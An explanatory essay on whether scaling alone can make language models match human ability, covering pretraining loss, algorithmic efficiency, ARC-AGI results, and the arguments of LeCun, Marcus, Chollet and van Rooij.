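The cost of running models explains much of this change. Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but that budget doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train smaller models on far more text than this ratio suggests because smaller models are cheaper to use.

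OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't plot size against ability for them. The models with known sizes changed in several ways at once, and developers have had little reason since 2022 to try increasing parameters alone. Recent successes and failures are therefore poor evidence about what adding only parameters does.

### Progress without a lower loss

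OpenAI's records show how much a model can improve without predicting text any better. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). These figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's, because code is a different kind of text.

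Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining, mostly from the shift to reasoning models.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index, which combines many tests of ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists these figures:

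| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. The larger model helped, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning helped about twice as much. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the ability scores came from tests with differing settings, so small gaps mean little.

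Scores on public measures also began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. In a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

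Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the progress in open models is not explained by lower loss. It predicts the scores of 19 open reasoning models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on Epoch AI's index from each model's loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction. Release date stands in for everything else that changed, so the result can't separate the effect of more reinforcement learning from that of better reinforcement learning.

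A model can also improve without getting larger. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on CLadder's counterfactual questions when it reasoned before answering, though its score on collider questions fell slightly.

All of this favours the all-compute reading over the other two, but it also makes it hard to say what counts as "without new methods". Training models to reason at length was new in 2024, so someone who had predicted in 2023 that scale alone would fall short could fairly count reasoning models as support. In 2026 this training is standard, and using more compute for it counts as scale. The same prediction made in 2026 therefore means that models will fall short even with more reasoning training, which the 2023 prediction did not claim.

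### Better methods and more compute

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations one year takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after.

If a company also triples its training compute every year, combining this with the sixfold gain from better methods is equivalent to an 18-fold annual increase in compute (6 × 3). Better methods would account for 62% of that growth on a log scale (log 6 / log 18).

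Kaplan says that recent gains in ability have come mostly from algorithmic progress. Radar Digital reports him saying that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable at the time. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that many used far fewer and that people usually overestimate the figure. The ability of these models therefore owes less to scale than people might assume.

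This is evidence against the view that recent progress came from larger training runs using the same methods. Larger runs might still succeed, because a company could use the better methods in them too.

Compute may have mattered more in earlier years. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper, found that methods had improved quickly but that growth in compute had contributed even more. Kaplan was describing a later period, so the two accounts don't conflict.

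Compute and methods are also hard to separate. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need a lot of it to test their ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most progress as a cycle of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If each fix counts as a new method, developers have hardly ever tried scale alone, which is what the same-recipe reading describes.

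### The fall in loss in 2026

After its long flat period, OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the company's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The exact ratio is uncertain, and Radar Digital gives METR's range as four to ten.

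By a formula like Chinchilla's, steady growth in compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly. A speed-up needs much faster growth in compute, better methods, or both. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and used the research and computing power it had built up. If so, some of the fall is delayed scaling, and the same-recipe reading is partly right. The sevenfold rate also wouldn't last, because it would have come partly from a one-time catch-up.

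Part of the speed-up could also be measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about it, and he notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of held-out code. Newer models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code in particular. But Ivanov got similar results for open models with web text and with code, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's loss also dropped sharply with an unreleased model in November.

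Public indices of model ability show no acceleration to match the break in OpenAI's loss. One possible reason is that models differ in how well they use longer answers. METR suggested this as a hypothesis on December 5, according to the Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Better pretraining probably contributed to those results, but reinforcement learning also shaped the models, and OpenAI hasn't published how they would have done without it.

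## Arguments over whether scale alone can match people

The usual argument that scale is enough has three premises:

1. Loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, text and computation.
2. A model with a lower loss can do more things.
3. No human ability is an exception.

If all three are true, a large enough model will match people at everything, including original thinking and causal reasoning.

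Two essays made the early case for scale. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back on 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that built in human knowledge, because computing kept getting cheaper. A year later OpenAI announced GPT-3, more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. The extra size kept improving results, though many people had expected it to bring little. The essayist Gwern concluded in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that networks would keep gaining new abilities as they grew, and judged in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that this had held up.

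The first premise has the most support, although each further drop in loss takes far more compute than the last. The second is generally true, but nobody can predict which ability will appear at which loss. The third is the weakest. Gwern defends it by arguing that once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common facts, fixing most of its remaining errors takes understanding. For example, being able to prove things helps a model predict the next line of a proof. Training therefore rewards any ability that leaves traces in text, but some abilities may leave very few. Mathematicians, for instance, publish their theorems but seldom record how they decided that a question was worth ten years of work.

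Someone could also accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because "large enough" might be larger than anyone can build.

Sutton himself doubts that language models are the way to match human thinking. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they imitate people, have no real goals and don't learn from the results of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, and would count that as another case of the bitter lesson because language models rely heavily on human knowledge.

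The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that AI still relied on human design. For example, image-recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. This is a good objection to the idea that computation alone is enough, but Sutton could answer that one such design choice helps networks recognise millions of kinds of object.

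### Running out of text

The simplest objection to relying on scale alone is that developers will run out of text. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, so developers could train on about nine times as much before they had used it all.

By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the shortage of text matters less than one might expect. The data term, 2085.43/D^0.3658, is 0.024 for 33 trillion tokens and 0.011 for 300 trillion. Using all the text in the world would lower the loss by only 0.013, and unlimited text would lower it by 0.024. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the formula. If they are anywhere near right, though, models have already gained most of the improvement in average predictions that more text can bring. That would also weaken the second premise,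 unless very small drops in loss bring large new abilities.

Developers' main answer is reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data, but that works best for tasks that a program can score.

Another answer is to build systems that learn more from each example. Mithil Vakde, an independent researcher, calls this the most important problem in AI. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, he describes training a small network from scratch to solve visual puzzles that much larger language models had failed to solve. The training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. Progress of this kind would support the view that AI can match humans, but not the view that present methods need only more scale.

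### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models lack a model of the physical world and can't get one from text. In his talks he compares a language model with a small child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow through the optic nerves at about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

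A large language model's training text comes to roughly the same number of bytes, and a person would need more than 100,000 years to read it. LeCun concludes that text is a very limited source of knowledge about the world, and that AI will need to learn from something like video.

The calculation measures signals, not what anyone learns from them. Most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as it was a moment before. Children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn what causes what, so the amount of it can't explain the difference. Touch and movement might, and that possibility supports LeCun's view better than the calculation does.

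Newer AI systems do build working models of simple worlds. In one game from ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, the player moves through a maze with guards. ARC Prize watched GPT-6 Astra play it with the ability to run code. Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then added programs for the rules of combat and the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened, so it was testing a causal model by experiment. But the maze is a grid that changes only when the player moves, so it is far simpler than a kitchen.

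LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which develops systems that predict what will happen in a simplified representation of a scene instead of predicting every pixel or word. These systems are also neural networks that learn from large amounts of data. His objection is to predicting text, and he could be right even if scale turned out to be enough for some other kind of network.

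### Abstraction and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks don't learn abstract rules. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it changed the last digit to 0. A person shown the same examples would probably have guessed that the rule was to copy the number. Marcus thinks AI needs symbolic parts, such as explicit rules and variables, as well as neural networks.

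François Chollet, a software engineer, makes a related objection. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. In 2019 he published ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to test intelligence in this sense. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For instance, the rule might be to fill the inside of green outlines with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

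For years, making models larger hardly improved their scores on these puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, four years later, scored 5%. The winner of a public contest in 2020 had already reached about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation explains that a language model answering immediately can only recall and blend patterns, and that even the base models of March 2026 still did badly.

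Several later methods scored much higher, and all of them do extra work while solving the puzzle. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% in December 2024, and 88% with far more computation, although OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles. Other teams reached 53.5% in 2024 with test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters for each puzzle. A third method, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the defining theme of that year, is the refinement loop, in which a system writes a program that might express the rule, runs it on the example pairs, finds the errors and revises it. Because the examples provide an exact check, this is the same cycle of proposing and checking that produced new results in mathematics.

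ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes each. The first scores in the table come from The Decoder and the rest from ARC Prize (2025) and ARC Prize's current list of results:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
| Mid-2025 | o3 | 1–2% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement loop | 54% |
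| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

GPT-4.5 scored zero despite its unusual size, while some tiny systems did well. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. That program and the neural system that won the 2025 contest together scored 31.53%, which Case and Danger take as evidence for mixing the two approaches, as Marcus recommends.

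So size was neither enough to solve these puzzles nor necessary. But the tiny systems can do nothing else, while the models that now score above 90% can also write software and prove theorems. Nobody has built a small model that does all three.

### Practice on similar puzzles

A high score could also come from training on similar puzzles. Developers can have a model generate millions of them, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of its ARC-AGI test, by accident or on purpose. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, its staff saw the model write "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its working. ARC-AGI files use those numbers for those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

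The third version, released in March 2026, was partly a response to this. Its designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

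A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as people to finish a level gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The designers cap the credit for using fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more, so a model that matched people's efficiency on the first of five levels in every game but finished no others would score just under 7%.

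At first the leading models didn't manage even that. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% at the launch and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* listed common reasons for failure. In one, a model correctly noticed what an action did nearby but misunderstood how the whole game worked. In July GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the second version but 7.8% on the third, as one would expect if much of its skill came from practice on grid puzzles.

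Then scores rose very quickly. These are the most recent results for three leading models, first under ARC Prize's standard conditions and then with software from each model's own developer that preserves its earlier reasoning:

| Model | Standard conditions | With developer's memory software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

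Much of the objection about practice does not apply to these results, because the models had not seen the private games. However, their developers may have trained them on many similar games they made themselves, a practice the designers had warned about. The gains are also uneven. Inkling 2 Small, a model that Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on the second version and 2.55% on the third.

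ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems, but says it was wrong. People are still much cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they completed.

Chollet's remaining objection is that AI's reasoning depends on what it already knows. The ARC Prize Foundation, where he designs the tests, wrote in its ARC-AGI-3 paper that AI reasons well only where the base model knows the field and something can check its answers exactly, whereas human reasoning is "*not* bound by domain knowledge". The claim about people is too strong, since a good lawyer usually can't find the fault in a jet engine. The claim about AI fits the gap between its proofs and its research proposals, but is harder to reconcile with its results on games whose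 rules no model knew beforehand.

### Learning after training

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so the model doesn't improve from its conversations, whereas a new employee improves over months. Sutton considers this a basic flaw.

The usual remedy is to give the model a memory outside its parameters. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Memory can matter more than thinking at length. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory software and its reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7% at maximum effort without that software.

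In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used a similar method with an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each agent tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions as it played, and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own.

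Whether keeping notes counts as learning depends partly on how learning is defined. A person who couldn't form new memories but kept an excellent diary could do many jobs. The diary would help less with things that people find hard to write down, such as a feel for which experiments are promising. The right note also becomes harder to find as notes accumulate. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person about 20 minutes at most, so even a perfect score is little evidence of an ability to learn over a year. *Continual-ARC* (2026) attempts to measure how systems acquire skills over a working lifetime.

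Developers also don't have to keep the parameters fixed. Test-time training already changes them for each puzzle. It is hard to keep changing them for years without damaging what the model already knows, and a solution would probably count as a new method.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

In 2024 Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist, and her colleagues claimed to have proved that no amount of computing power in the real world could produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagines an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who can draw as many examples as she likes from a source D. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. Her task is to find a program A, below a certain length, whose behaviour suits the situation slightly more often than random choice would:

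Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that suit situation s. If 5 out of 100 behaviours are suitable, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to do a little better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the length n of the situation's description grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Van Rooij and her colleagues connect this to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples of questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that either a short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which. If Ingenia had a fast method that could learn from any source of data, she could apply it to these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If it beat the coin, the first case would be true. But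 Perfect-vs-Chance is so hard that researchers believe no fast method solves it, so Ingenia can't have one. AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect this step, because the new algorithm is still much too slow to count as fast here.

The flaw is in the words "any source". Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that D first stands for human behaviour and later for any data that a computer can generate quickly. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn from such data and still fail completely on the output of a cryptographic function, which is designed to look random.

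Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. No step of the proof changes if we replace human behaviour with the labels on a standard collection of photographs, so learning to label those photographs should be impossible too, but neural networks have done it since 2012. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

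Defenders could answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones, so human behaviour must contain unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy replies that people would need pen and paper for this. If the data included their written steps, the behaviour would be easier to learn. If it left them out, the task would be like predicting a coded message without the key, which people can't do either.

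The requirement is also very low. A chatbot's replies suit the situation far more often than random strings of words would, so in everyday conversation chatbots already do what the proof is supposed to rule out. This doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, which is about how the difficulty grows as situations get longer, but it suggests that the theorem isn't about the data developers use.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human-like intelligence. He thinks any repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like" and a way to allow for the built-in tendencies that make some networks good at some kinds of data, but nobody has either.

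### What each side means by scale

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the best-known survey on the question in March 2025. It asked 475 respondents how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

With that many answers, the figure has a margin of error of only about 4 points either way. The wording is a bigger problem, because reasoning models were then a few months old and respondents could have counted them as a current approach or as a departure from current approaches. AGI also has no agreed meaning. The answers came before nearly all the results in mathematics and a year before ARC-AGI-3, so they are poor evidence of what researchers think now. They do show that most respondents had doubts about scale at the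 time.

Much of the argument since then has been between people who mean different things by "scale". In 2021 the blogger nostalgebraist predicted, in *larger language models may disappoint you*, that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. The prediction was badly wrong about language models in general but, at least on ARC-AGI-1, much closer to right about making GPT-3 larger without changing how it was trained.

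Chollet's early criticism was also of scaling up the same recipe, and results on the puzzles supported him. But the ARC-AGI-3 paper counts extra computation at the time of use as a second kind of scaling, and by that definition scaling did beat the first two versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so both sides can cite the model as support.

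Marcus's view is even harder to refute, because he counts code as symbolic. He wrote in 2025 that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated him, since they did better when they could run code. He has a point, as Astra's maze programs are explicit rules with variables. But those rules were written by a neural network, not an engineer, after training that rewarded it for solving problems. Sutton could fairly call that a general method that makes use of computation.

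They also disagree about when to say AI has caught up. On September 6, 2026, after Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived." Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang never defined the term, but criticizes Marcus for arguing from a bet with ten requirements, several of which sound more like superintelligence than AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and doesn't think Astra has it.

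In March, The Decoder reported Chollet's view that anyone who believes AGI is possible should expect it to solve ARC-AGI-3 eventually, because ordinary people can. AI solved it within about six months. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. If a model passes, that will be evidence for or against scale alone only if its developer reveals what changed besides the amount of computation, which leading companies rarely do.
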